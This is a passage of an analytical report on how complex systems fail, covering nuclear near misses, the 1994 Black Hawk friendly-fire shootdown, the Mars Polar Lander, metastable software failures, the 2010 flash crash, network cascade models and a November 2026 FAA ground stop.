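### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

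In 1990 Roberts proposed a rough test for high reliability, which an organisation passes if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. America's nuclear forces seemed to pass. No weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and no false alarm had started a war. The forces also had money, discipline and constant training. Scott Sagan thought that this made them a hard test for Perrow's theory and an easy one for its rival. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he searched formerly classified archives to find out how the forces had achieved their record.

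Several of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

- **The bear.** A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was a bear.
- **The test launch.** At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, an Atlas missile stood ready for a test when the alert began, a story that Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles there, then launched the Atlas over the Pacific on schedule. Nobody seems to have considered how this might look from Moscow.
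- **The missile from Cuba.** Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. A tape simulating an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon.

Sagan's most instructive case is the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling the radar station there so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had broken down. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons. If it had crashed onto the station and one had exploded, the explosion would have destroyed the station and looked like the attack that the crew was there to confirm or rule out. In the actual crash, the conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

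Mistakes also recurred. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts a false alert in 1979, when training data entered the warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. The United States began preparing to retaliate. A simulation tape had already caused trouble in 1962. Sagan blames politics, cover-ups and incomprehension for how little people learned from such events.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favours Perrow's view and that the clean record owed a good deal to luck. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed that organisations could eliminate accidents. A near miss can support either side. The officer on the runway can be taken as evidence that the system nearly failed or that its people were able to rescue it. The Vandenberg launch is harder for the optimists to explain, since nobody caught that mistake. On balance, Sagan's conclusion seems right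 for these forces, though it does not establish how often such organisations fail.

### Practical drift over Iraq

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, studied an accident that arose between units that were each doing their jobs more or less sensibly. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather over northern Iraq, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying members of the coalition that protected the Kurds there. An AWACS aircraft, a flying radar station, was controlling the airspace. The fighters, the helicopters and the AWACS all belonged to one task force under one commander.

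The task force had a written plan that should have kept them apart, but over nearly three years the units had departed from it in ways that suited their own work.

| The plan | What people did | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the no-fly zone before anyone else enters | Helicopters often went in first | They usually flew only to a town just inside the border |
| Aircraft entering the zone change to its radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the previous one | Their trips were short, and controllers could still reach them |
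| AWACS controllers keep track of all friendly aircraft | They followed the helicopters only loosely | Helicopters kept irregular hours and disappeared from radar behind mountains |

The fighter pilots believed they were the first in the zone that day. When two slow aircraft appeared on their radar, the pilots checked for the zone's identification code. The helicopters were transmitting a different one, because nobody had told their crews that the zone had its own. The pilots reported the contacts to the AWACS twice, but nobody aboard it mentioned the Black Hawks. The pilots also could not hear the helicopters on the radio. They flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and fired.

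In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook calls the process behind such accidents "practical drift", the slow movement of local practice away from written procedure. People write the rules for the worst case. On ordinary days the units hardly depend on one another, so the rules seem fussy and each unit adjusts them to its own work. This is harmless as long as the units remain loosely coupled. When events suddenly make them tightly coupled, each unit follows its own practice and assumes that the others are still following the rules.

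The freedom that high-reliability researchers admired can therefore cause an accident. On a carrier, dozens of people watch one another all day, so they soon notice when someone departs from the routine. The helicopter crews and fighter pilots in Iraq worked from different bases and had little chance to notice that their habits no longer matched.

### Safety as a control problem

In the method of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, an analyst starts with unacceptable outcomes, derives from them the constraints that a system must never violate, and then asks who or what enforces each one. This enforcer, called a controller, might be a pilot, a computer program or a government department. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which reviews Leveson's book of the same name, divides the controller's task into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Understanding requires a model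 of the process, in the controller's head or code, and feedback to keep that model up to date. Many accidents happen because the model is wrong.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999 as it was about to land.

| Part of the control loop | In the lander |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The engines must not stop until the lander is on the ground |
| Controller | The landing software |
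| Feedback | Sensors in the legs that detect contact |
| Controller's model | A stored value, "landed" or "not landed" |
| Action | Shut down the engines |

The lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up. The jolt could make the sensors register contact with the ground, and the software would store that signal. At 40 metres the software began to use the stored signal, and it most probably treated it as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second. Under Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, some nine times the intended speed. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the investigators could not confirm this explanation.

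If they were right, no part had broken. The sensors responded to a jolt, as such sensors do, and the software met its written requirements. A second copy of the software would have made the same mistake. The remedy was to discard any signal from before the final descent. The loop among the people involved was also faulty, because engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false signals, but the software's requirements did not mention it.

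Leveson's book analyses the Black Hawk shootdown in the same way. The fighter pilots' model of the airspace contained no friendly helicopters, and the AWACS crew did not correct it. The task force's commanders also had a wrong model, because they had the written plan but little feedback about what crews actually did. On this view, an organisation can detect practical drift if it compares its rules with its practice.

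Leveson, Dulac and Marais criticised both schools in their paper. They argue, against the high-reliability researchers, that reliability and safety are different properties. The lander's software, for example, reliably did the wrong thing. They also argue that letting the person on the spot decide is not enough, because a choice can be sensible locally and dangerous for the system as a whole. They think Perrow was too pessimistic about engineering because he concentrated on redundancy, when designers can also simplify a system or remove a hazard. This is slightly unfair, since Perrow did want safer reactor designs.

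Perrow could still ask how an analyst can list interactions that nobody has imagined. Part of the answer is that a constraint rules out an outcome, whatever the cause. "Never stop the engines above the ground" covers false signals that no engineer has thought of. But to follow that rule, the software needs another way to tell how high the craft is, and someone has to notice that need.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that a model's benchmark scores describe one component and cannot by themselves establish that the system around it is safe. They also say that people knew of the hazards behind most famous disasters but failed to act for social, political or economic reasons. Yet they repeat Perrow's point that designers would probably have removed a failure they had foreseen. The two claims are compatible if the people who knew about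 a hazard were not the people who could redesign the system.

### Accidents that begin in procurement

Ding, a political scientist, finds that situation in military software. He argues that both schools start too late, when an organisation is already using a system somebody else designed. American forces have usually bought software in a fixed sequence. They specify it, a contractor designs and builds it, and operators test it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. His cases involve conventional software and automation, but he thinks their lessons apply to military AI.

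In July 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display gave the aircraft's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. In the 1970s an engineer at RCA, the contractor, who had combat experience, had pushed unsuccessfully for the display to show this. By his account, the Navy reviewed the software specification in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

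Ding gives a similar account of the Patriot air defence batteries that fired on allied aircraft in 2003, and of the destroyer John S. McCain, which hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's captain had got used to running its confusing navigation system in backup mode, which removed some safeguards. His freedom to work around procedures added to the danger, although high-reliability researchers generally count such freedom as a source of safety.

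Ding's contrasting case is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force software team had developed the flight-planning tool in close contact with its users, and when the tool began to fail under the load, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

Three accidents and one success cannot establish how much of the risk comes from procurement. The armed forces bought a great deal of other software in the same way, and most of it presumably caused no deaths. Ding acknowledges that the Kabul case covers a single mission. One explanation of the Vincennes error also fits Perrow's argument very well. The system may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the American one. Ding replies that the software should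 at least have alerted them to the change. The two explanations are compatible, because a poor design process can create the interactions that later surprise operators.

### What one chain of command provides

The habits of high-reliability organisations depend on conditions that few groups of separate organisations have. Rochlin and colleagues observed that carrier officers rarely hoard information, because each of them benefits when the whole ship does well. Senior enlisted specialists move from ship to ship and take their knowledge with them. The formal hierarchy, which seems to disappear during flight operations, settles the rare disputes that people cannot settle by argument. Budgets also matter, and Ding notes that many of the military operations in these studies, such as flying outside combat, protected safety from competing goals.

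Competing companies have reasons to keep their problems to themselves, and they have no common superior who can order one of them to pay for slack that mainly benefits another. The units in northern Iraq shared a commander and their practices still diverged, so a common superior is not enough.

Roberts acknowledges that the research covers little. The team studied parts of larger organisations, which she writes did not necessarily represent the whole. Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran Diablo Canyon carefully, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. She wants more work on organisations that contribute to others' failures or fail alongside them, but such studies are expensive and need large teams from several disciplines.

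It is much harder to shift authority to the person with the relevant knowledge when that person works for another organisation. Better training in Karlsruhe would not have let its controllers take over the two aircraft above Überlingen, because Zurich had the authority to direct those aircraft.

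## When do failures spread faster than people can understand them?

The controllers in Karlsruhe understood what was about to happen over Überlingen and still could not stop it. Understanding a failure is only part of containing it. People have to detect it, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, and they succeed only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time until the failure becomes irreversible.

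In Karlsruhe the early steps took very little time, but the action never happened because the telephone lines to Zurich were down. At Three Mile Island people had about two hours, and diagnosis took nearly all of that time. The total delay is the sum of the time each step takes, so an organisation gains little from a faster alarm if it cannot reach whoever has to act on it.

Many failures also grow while people are diagnosing them. Suppose a fault begins on one server and the number of affected servers doubles every minute. After ten minutes of diagnosis, 1,024 servers are affected. An engineer could have restarted the first server by hand, but nobody can do that for a thousand, so even a correct diagnosis comes too late for that remedy.

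Extra staff help surprisingly little. A team that can repair 64 servers at once has six minutes before the fault outgrows it, and a team twice that size has seven. Slowing the fault so that it doubles every two minutes instead of every minute would give the original team twelve. As long as growth is exponential, slack adds more time than a bigger response team does. Real failures eventually stop doubling because they run out of things to break, but by then much of the damage is done.

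A failure can also slow the people responding to it. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) describes the Facebook outage of 4 October 2021, which began with a mistaken command during routine maintenance. A bug in an auditing tool let the command run, and the command disconnected all the company's data centres. Facebook's name servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its sites, then automatically stopped announcing themselves. The network failure also kept engineers out of the affected systems, even when they tried to reach them in person. The outage lasted six hours, although a single company owned the tool, the data centres and the name servers.

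### How one failure leads to others

The simplest model of spreading has one number, *R*, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. One initial failure causes *R* others, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

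An *R* of 0.9 gives an expected total of 10, and an *R* of 0.99 gives 100. When *R* is near 1, small changes in it therefore have a large effect on the total. Raising *R* from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the expected total, and a company might raise *R* that much by adding a few connections for convenience.

This is hard to notice. In the table, the number of further failures that each failure causes is assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when a failure has many small, independent chances of causing another.

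| *R* | Expected total | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Half or more of all incidents end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1 failure |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1 or 2 failures |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 1 or 2 failures |

The expected totals in the last two rows differ tenfold, almost entirely because of rare, very large incidents. A typical incident looks the same in both. Somebody would have to trace the consequences of several hundred failures to tell 0.9 from 0.99 with much confidence, and the system would probably have changed by then.

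A single organisation cannot observe *R* if failures cross its boundary. Suppose that each failure at either of two companies causes, on average, 0.6 more at the same company and 0.5 at the other. A company that traces only in-house failures will correctly measure 0.6 for itself and expect an average total of 2.5 failures, but the true *R* is 1.1. When *R* is above 1, the expected total no longer converges, and in this example about 18% of initial faults would set off a sequence that stops only when no parts are left to fail.

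Companies could find the true figure by pooling their records. Forscey and colleagues explain that companies often don't because much of what connects digital systems is proprietary, and there are commercial and legal reasons to keep it from outsiders. They conclude that no single player can fully understand or manage such risks.

The model gives every part the same constant *R*, but in a real system the first failures often use up slack and make later ones more likely. It also leaves out repair, and it does not describe common-cause failures, which Forscey and colleagues call "contagion". In such failures, most of the damage may be done before anyone starts to diagnose it, whatever *R* is.

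### Overload that outlives its cause

In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour keeps it there after the shock has passed. Fixing the original fault early may therefore not help at all, although it should at least help in the spreading model. Nathan Bronson and colleagues introduced the term to computing in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using simplified versions of failures at Facebook.

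Retries are the standard example. Suppose a service can handle 1,200 requests a second and normally receives 1,000. The programs that send these requests, called clients, wait one second for an answer and try again up to three times if none comes. Then a fault halves the service's capacity for ten seconds.

| | New requests per second | Total with retries | Capacity | Useful answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
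| Before the fault | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| During the fault | 1,000 | Rises towards 4,000 | 600 | Falls to 0 |
| After the repair | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0 |

In the last row, the service is healthy and has enough capacity, but it produces nothing of use because of the queue that built up during the fault, when requests arrived faster than it could answer them. Once more than 1,200 requests are waiting, a new request will wait over a second even at full capacity. By the time the service answers, the client has given up and sent the request again, so the service uses all its capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for. Every request now arrives four times, which makes 4,000 a second, and the queue keeps growing. Brooker (2021), an engineer's blog post about the paper, describes this version of the problem.

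Without retries, the service would have recovered by itself. A ten-second fault would have left a backlog of about 4,000 requests, which the spare capacity of 200 a second would have cleared in 20 seconds. But retries multiply demand by four, and the service can handle only 1,200 requests a second. The operators therefore have to either cut new demand below 300 a second, which means turning away more than 70% of their customers, or restart the service and empty the queue.

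By the same arithmetic, the service would need to handle more than 4,000 requests a second, over three times its current capacity, for capacity alone to prevent this loop at normal demand. Few companies would pay for that. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, found that operators knowingly run systems in the vulnerable range because it is more efficient.

Retries also multiply across organisations. If a request passes through three services in a row, and each tries the next one up to four times, a fault at the far end can turn one customer's click into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts, even though each service's own setting looks modest.

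Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable. These counts cannot be used to estimate a rate for the industry, because companies choose which incidents to write up and how much to reveal, but they are evidence that the problem is not limited to Facebook.

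Researchers usually treat metastable failure as self-sustaining overload. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that overload is a symptom, and that the cause is a cycle in which components that would each stabilise alone keep destabilising one another. In their simulation, a server can handle 35 requests per time step, demand is 30, and clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovers from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog grows without limit even though demand has returned to 30.

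Their account suggests a less disruptive remedy than turning customers away. If the server queues new requests separately from retries and always serves the new ones first, the failure disappears in the simulation. In the example above, the 1,000 new requests a second would fit within the capacity of 1,200, so the service could work through its backlog. Clients could also wait longer after each failed attempt, but that adds delay.

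They also describe a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. That failure was self-sustaining too, though it did not look like overload. The example is a reason to prefer their definition to the older one, at least for engineers who want to know what to search for.

This cycle fits the definition of an interaction-level risk almost exactly, yet whoever runs the server can apply the queueing remedy alone if the server can distinguish retries from new requests. It may not be able to do so unless the clients label them. One organisation can therefore sometimes contain a danger it shares with others, provided they give it a small amount of information.

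Brooker thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of their idea, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew about such problems. If he is right, Perrow's claim that nobody can foresee the dangerous combinations does not apply well here. Engineers can calculate the threshold of 300 requests a second before anything goes wrong. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler model for the same purpose.

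But an engineer can only model the loops that somebody has thought of. Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. The 2026 paper offers a partial answer, a way to prove that a system recovers from every shock of a specified type without first finding the loop that the shock would set off. The paper describes this as a modest first step and predicts that new types of shock will expose new weaknesses, much as new attacks do in computer security.

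### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* reconstructs the events, based on work by staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Much of the trading was automated, but the staff's explanation does not involve AI. The program they place at the start of the collapse followed one fixed rule.

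The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, did a large share of the trading. In Eastern time, the main events were these:

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its other investments. The program aims to make up 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
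- **2:41.** After a day of falling prices, the market begins to plunge. It drops another 5–6% in under five minutes.
- **2:45:13.** Over the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth. Together they end up holding only about 200 more than before.
- **2:45:28.** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's computers automatically pause trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
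- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The price steadies and then climbs.
- **2:49.** Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which cost $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent. A minute later they are back at $39.51.
- **3:08.** The E-mini has almost returned to its price before the plunge.

CME Group later testified that, just before the pause, the sale of 1,100 contracts moved the price by 12.75 points, more than 1% of the index, in about half a second. No person could have detected and diagnosed the move in time, let alone decided what to do.

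The selling program could also speed up its own selling, because every contract it sold added to the volume, and higher volume made it sell more. If buyers kept their contracts, each sale would lead to only 0.09 further sales in the next minute. But if the contracts changed hands repeatedly, as they did in those 14 seconds, and each one sold led to about eleven trades within a minute, each sale would lead to roughly one more, an *R* of 1. This calculation is based on the program's rule and is not a finding of the regulators, though they did conclude that the program had sped up as volume rose. Its designers had treated volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it mostly came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

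Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade to measure how much slack the market had. Some traders normally buy from people in a hurry to sell and then quickly sell on. Over the four days studied, this group's combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The high-frequency traders in the group did not change their pattern of trading during the crash, but the slower market makers did.

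#### What the pause did

Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange's safeguard, known as stop logic, halts trading when a run of these sales would otherwise move the E-mini by more than six points. For five seconds, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but nothing trades. The market then reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day.

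The stop logic could pause trading before anyone had diagnosed the problem, because it only had to detect a dangerous pattern of orders. The regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their explanation, and others still dispute it.

But the pause applied only to the exchange's own market. While the E-mini recovered, many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. CME Group then urged regulators to require similar pauses in every stock and futures market, and regulators later introduced them for individual shares.

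The pause may also get too much credit for the recovery. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) noticed that reports of trades in a large index fund began reaching the market later and later at about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they could not trust the prices they were seeing, and returned once they knew which ones were old. The researchers call this idea preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. Because the pause and the labelling came within seconds of each other, the data may never separate their effects.

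#### Who or what started it?

CME Group disputed the regulators' account as soon as it appeared. It said that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and that more than half of the fund's selling took place while prices were rising (CME Group, 2010). The second figure agrees with the regulators' finding that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause. CME Group had a reputation to protect, but these numbers count against the view that the fund pushed the market down by itself.

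In 2015 US prosecutors alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, had also contributed to the 2010 flash crash. He had been placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which can make other traders expect prices to fall. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports his guilty plea. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

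Aldrich and colleagues, whose draft came out before Sarao's guilty plea, think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. His orders sat far from the current price, and on the days they examined, such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They found the data consistent with the official account of the fund's role. They could not rule out that some trading programs left the market in response to Sarao's distant orders. His plea settles what he did and intended, but it is weak evidence about why prices fell as far as they did.

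CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash, and added that regulators agreed. Its claim about the regulators relies on a reading of the official account that favours the futures market, because that account begins with a sale of futures.

The market had very few willing buyers left, which explains the size of the fall better than any of the proposed triggers. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up available orders to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. If that is broadly right, monitoring how much selling the market can still absorb is more useful than looking for the order that triggered the crash. It is also harder, because buyers can cancel their orders at any moment.

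### Do links absorb shocks or spread them?

A link between markets can help absorb a fall in prices and also spread it. When E-mini futures became cheaper than the shares they represent, arbitrage traders bought the futures and sold the shares. This gave the futures market badly needed buyers, but it also carried the fall into the stock market.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen think the crash got worse when arbitrage between trading venues broke down, leaving a large seller with only the buyers in one venue. In their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, they describe their evidence for this breakdown as suggestive. An INSEAD Knowledge article about the study adds that the shares whose prices first stopped matching across venues were also the first to crash. This order fits their explanation, but traders may equally have abandoned arbitrage because they sensed trouble in those shares.

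Mathematical models of networks help explain when a link is useful. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi study banks that owe one another money. A bank that loses more than its spare funds cannot repay the banks it borrowed from, so they bear part of the loss.

Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10, and they owe one another enough to pass on any loss beyond that. Only the numbers in this example are invented, not the pattern.

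| Loss at one bank | Ring, where each bank owes only the next | Every bank owes every other | Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 banks fail | 1 bank fails | 5 banks fail |
| 200 | 10 banks fail | 10 banks fail | 5 banks fail |

In a system of ten banks that all owe one another, each with spare funds of 10, a bank that loses 55 absorbs 10 and passes on 45. Each of the other nine loses 5, and they all survive. If the first bank loses 200 instead, each of the others loses about 21, and they all fail. Dense links are the best arrangement when the initial loss is smaller than the spare funds of the whole system, here 100, and among the worst when it is larger. For these larger losses, weak links between groups of banks are better because they leave more of the loss with the failed banks' outside creditors.

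A bank doesn't know how much spare money the whole system has, so it can't tell from its own accounts whether dense links between banks would absorb a shock or spread it. Many small shocks would also mislead it, since each one would seem to confirm that dense links are safe.

The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled networks that need each other to function in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). A 2010 follow-up with the same title illustrates this with power stations and the computer servers that control them. When a station fails, the servers it supplies go down, other stations lose their control signals, and failures pass back and forth until nothing more fails.

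In the model, each node in one network depends on one node in the other, and a node works only while it belongs to the main connected group in its own network. Let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, *k* the average number of links per node, and *P* the fraction still working at the end. If both networks have random links, then

- for one network alone, *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*));
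- for two interdependent networks, *P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node is still attached to the main group. The second formula squares it because a node must now be attached in both networks.

The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) identifies abrupt collapse as the main difference between interdependent and isolated networks. With four links per node, a single network that loses 39% of its nodes still has about 54% of them working, and it declines gradually until roughly three-quarters are gone. Two interdependent networks have about 46% working after an initial loss of 35%, but at a loss of just under 39%, the working fraction drops from 31% to nothing. Measurements taken shortly before this threshold therefore give an operator little hint of what one more failure will do.

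A single network survives random failures better if a few nodes have very many links, because a random failure will probably miss them. But Buldyrev and colleagues also found that such nodes make interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, since a well-connected node may depend on a poorly connected one in the other network, which is easy to cut off.

Their model is bleak partly because a link between its two networks can only do harm, while a real control signal also lets operators reroute power and contain a failure. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2012), by Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht, gives such links a benefit. In its model, units of load land on nodes at random. A node that reaches its limit sheds one unit to each neighbour, which may push the neighbours to their limits too. Adding a few links between two separate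 networks makes the largest cascades in each less likely, because each can pass load to the other. With too many links, cascades spread from each network into the other, and the joint system also carries more load in total. The best number of links lies in between. The same pattern appeared in graphs based on real interconnected power grids.

The three models simplify in different ways:

| Model | What passes along a link | Main assumptions | What is missing |
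|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Unpaid debt | Banks are alike, and all debts fall due together | Panic, forced sales that lower prices, banks cutting their links |
| Buldyrev and colleagues | Loss of function | One-to-one dependence, random initial failures | Load, partial service, repair |
| Brummitt and colleagues | Excess load | Each node can hold as much load as it has links | The physics of electric current, operators who step in |

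These models all calculate how far a failure spreads, but none represents time realistically, so an operator cannot use them to predict whether there will be ten minutes to respond or half a second. Nor can anyone use their formulas to work out a safe number of links for a real power grid or banking system. The models do give reason to doubt that a connection is safe or dangerous in itself, because the same link can absorb a small shock and spread a large one.

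Brummitt and colleagues found that when two linked networks have different capacities, the number of links that best protects one is not the number that best protects the other, so their owners may disagree about how many to build. Each owner then has a reason to add capacity at the other's expense, which the researchers compare to an arms race.

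## What caused the large infrastructure outages of 2024 to 2026?

Four large outages between 2024 and 2026 began during routine operations. The security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update, a program at Amazon refreshed an address record, bugs disrupted Microsoft's email service, and a contractor installed a network device for American air traffic control. Nobody has shown that AI caused any of them, but the last two came a day apart in November 2026 and started an argument about whether AI was responsible.

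### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and also runs its air traffic control. Its 22 en route centres direct aircraft at high altitude through radio and radar sites across the country. The contractor L3Harris owns the telecommunications network that carries the voice and radar data, and has operated it since 2002, according to TechSpot's *Two routers that couldn't work together disrupted 18,000 US flights* (2026).

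Much of the network still uses time-division multiplexing, an old technique that gives each signal a fixed turn on a shared line. Newer networks cut data into labelled packets, which travel whenever there is room. L3Harris has been replacing copper lines with fibre. It has also been replacing Cisco routers made between 2001 and 2006 with equipment from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that by December the FAA counted 3,700 finished conversions and 1,500 still to do. Until the work is complete, old and new equipment have to share the network. The device that L3Harris was installing at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, translates between them.

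The sequence below combines an FAA statement relayed in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) with testimony by FAA administrator Bryan Bedford reported in MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

- **21 October.** L3Harris technicians try to install the device and fail.
- **13 November.** A technician tries again. The device has trouble configuring itself because the main fibre line has a fault. The technician forces the installation through, and a flood of messages starts on a backup copper line.
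- **About 3:30 p.m. Eastern time.** Radar feeds and radio links have become unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The FAA halts departures nationwide, with about 3,500 aircraft in the air. All of them land safely.
- **During the stop.** Investigators find excess traffic at El Dorado and at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris blocks both sites, and the network stabilises.
- **8:15 p.m.** Flights resume.

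The technician did not know about the faulty fibre, Bedford added in Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026).

The weakness of the old equipment probably explains more than the size of the flood, which was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. An ordinary web server can handle more than that, though the figure may understate the load because the new device was broadcasting, or sending the same message to many others at once. According to Burke (2026), in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the new routers kept working while the old Cisco equipment became erratic. An unnamed source told Burke that L3Harris should have switched broadcasting off on a network with such old routers. The FAA has since disabled broadcasting on the routers where the trouble began and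 on about 60 similar ones.

When a radio frequency fails, switching to a backup seldom takes more than a minute (Scribner, 2026, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*). Backups helped less than usual on 13 November, when controllers reported trouble on both their main and backup lines. This looks like a common-cause failure inside a cascade, since one flood disturbed lines that were supposed to stand in for each other.

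The FAA contained the danger to passengers by holding departures nationwide before anyone had diagnosed the fault. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says it did this "out of an abundance of caution". The stop worked because aircraft can wait at a gate for as long as necessary, but not in the air. Controllers kept working with the radio frequencies and radar feeds they still had until every flight had landed.

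The ground stop kept flights safe but disrupted travel. Airlines and other operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause all the cancellations. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) puts cancellations over three days at more than 18,000, with over 1.5 million passengers affected. The ground stop was the longest nationwide one since the attacks of September 2001.

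#### Who controlled which part

| Organisation | What it controlled | What lay outside its reach |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Departures, air traffic control, the contract with L3Harris | The network's logs, according to Duffy |
| L3Harris | The network, its monitoring, the installation at El Dorado | Flights, and the software inside other companies' routers |
| HPE | The design of the new device | How L3Harris configured it |
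| Cisco | The design of the old routers | How long others kept using them |
| Airlines | Their schedules, crews and aircraft | The network and the decision to stop |

Containing the failure therefore took two organisations, because the FAA had the authority to stop flights but needed L3Harris to isolate the two sites. *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (Funk, 2026) reports Duffy's argument that the ground stop could have ended sooner if L3Harris had located the device faster. Halting departures gave L3Harris time to find the problem, but more passengers were stuck on the ground the longer the search took.

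#### What the contractor found and what the FAA found

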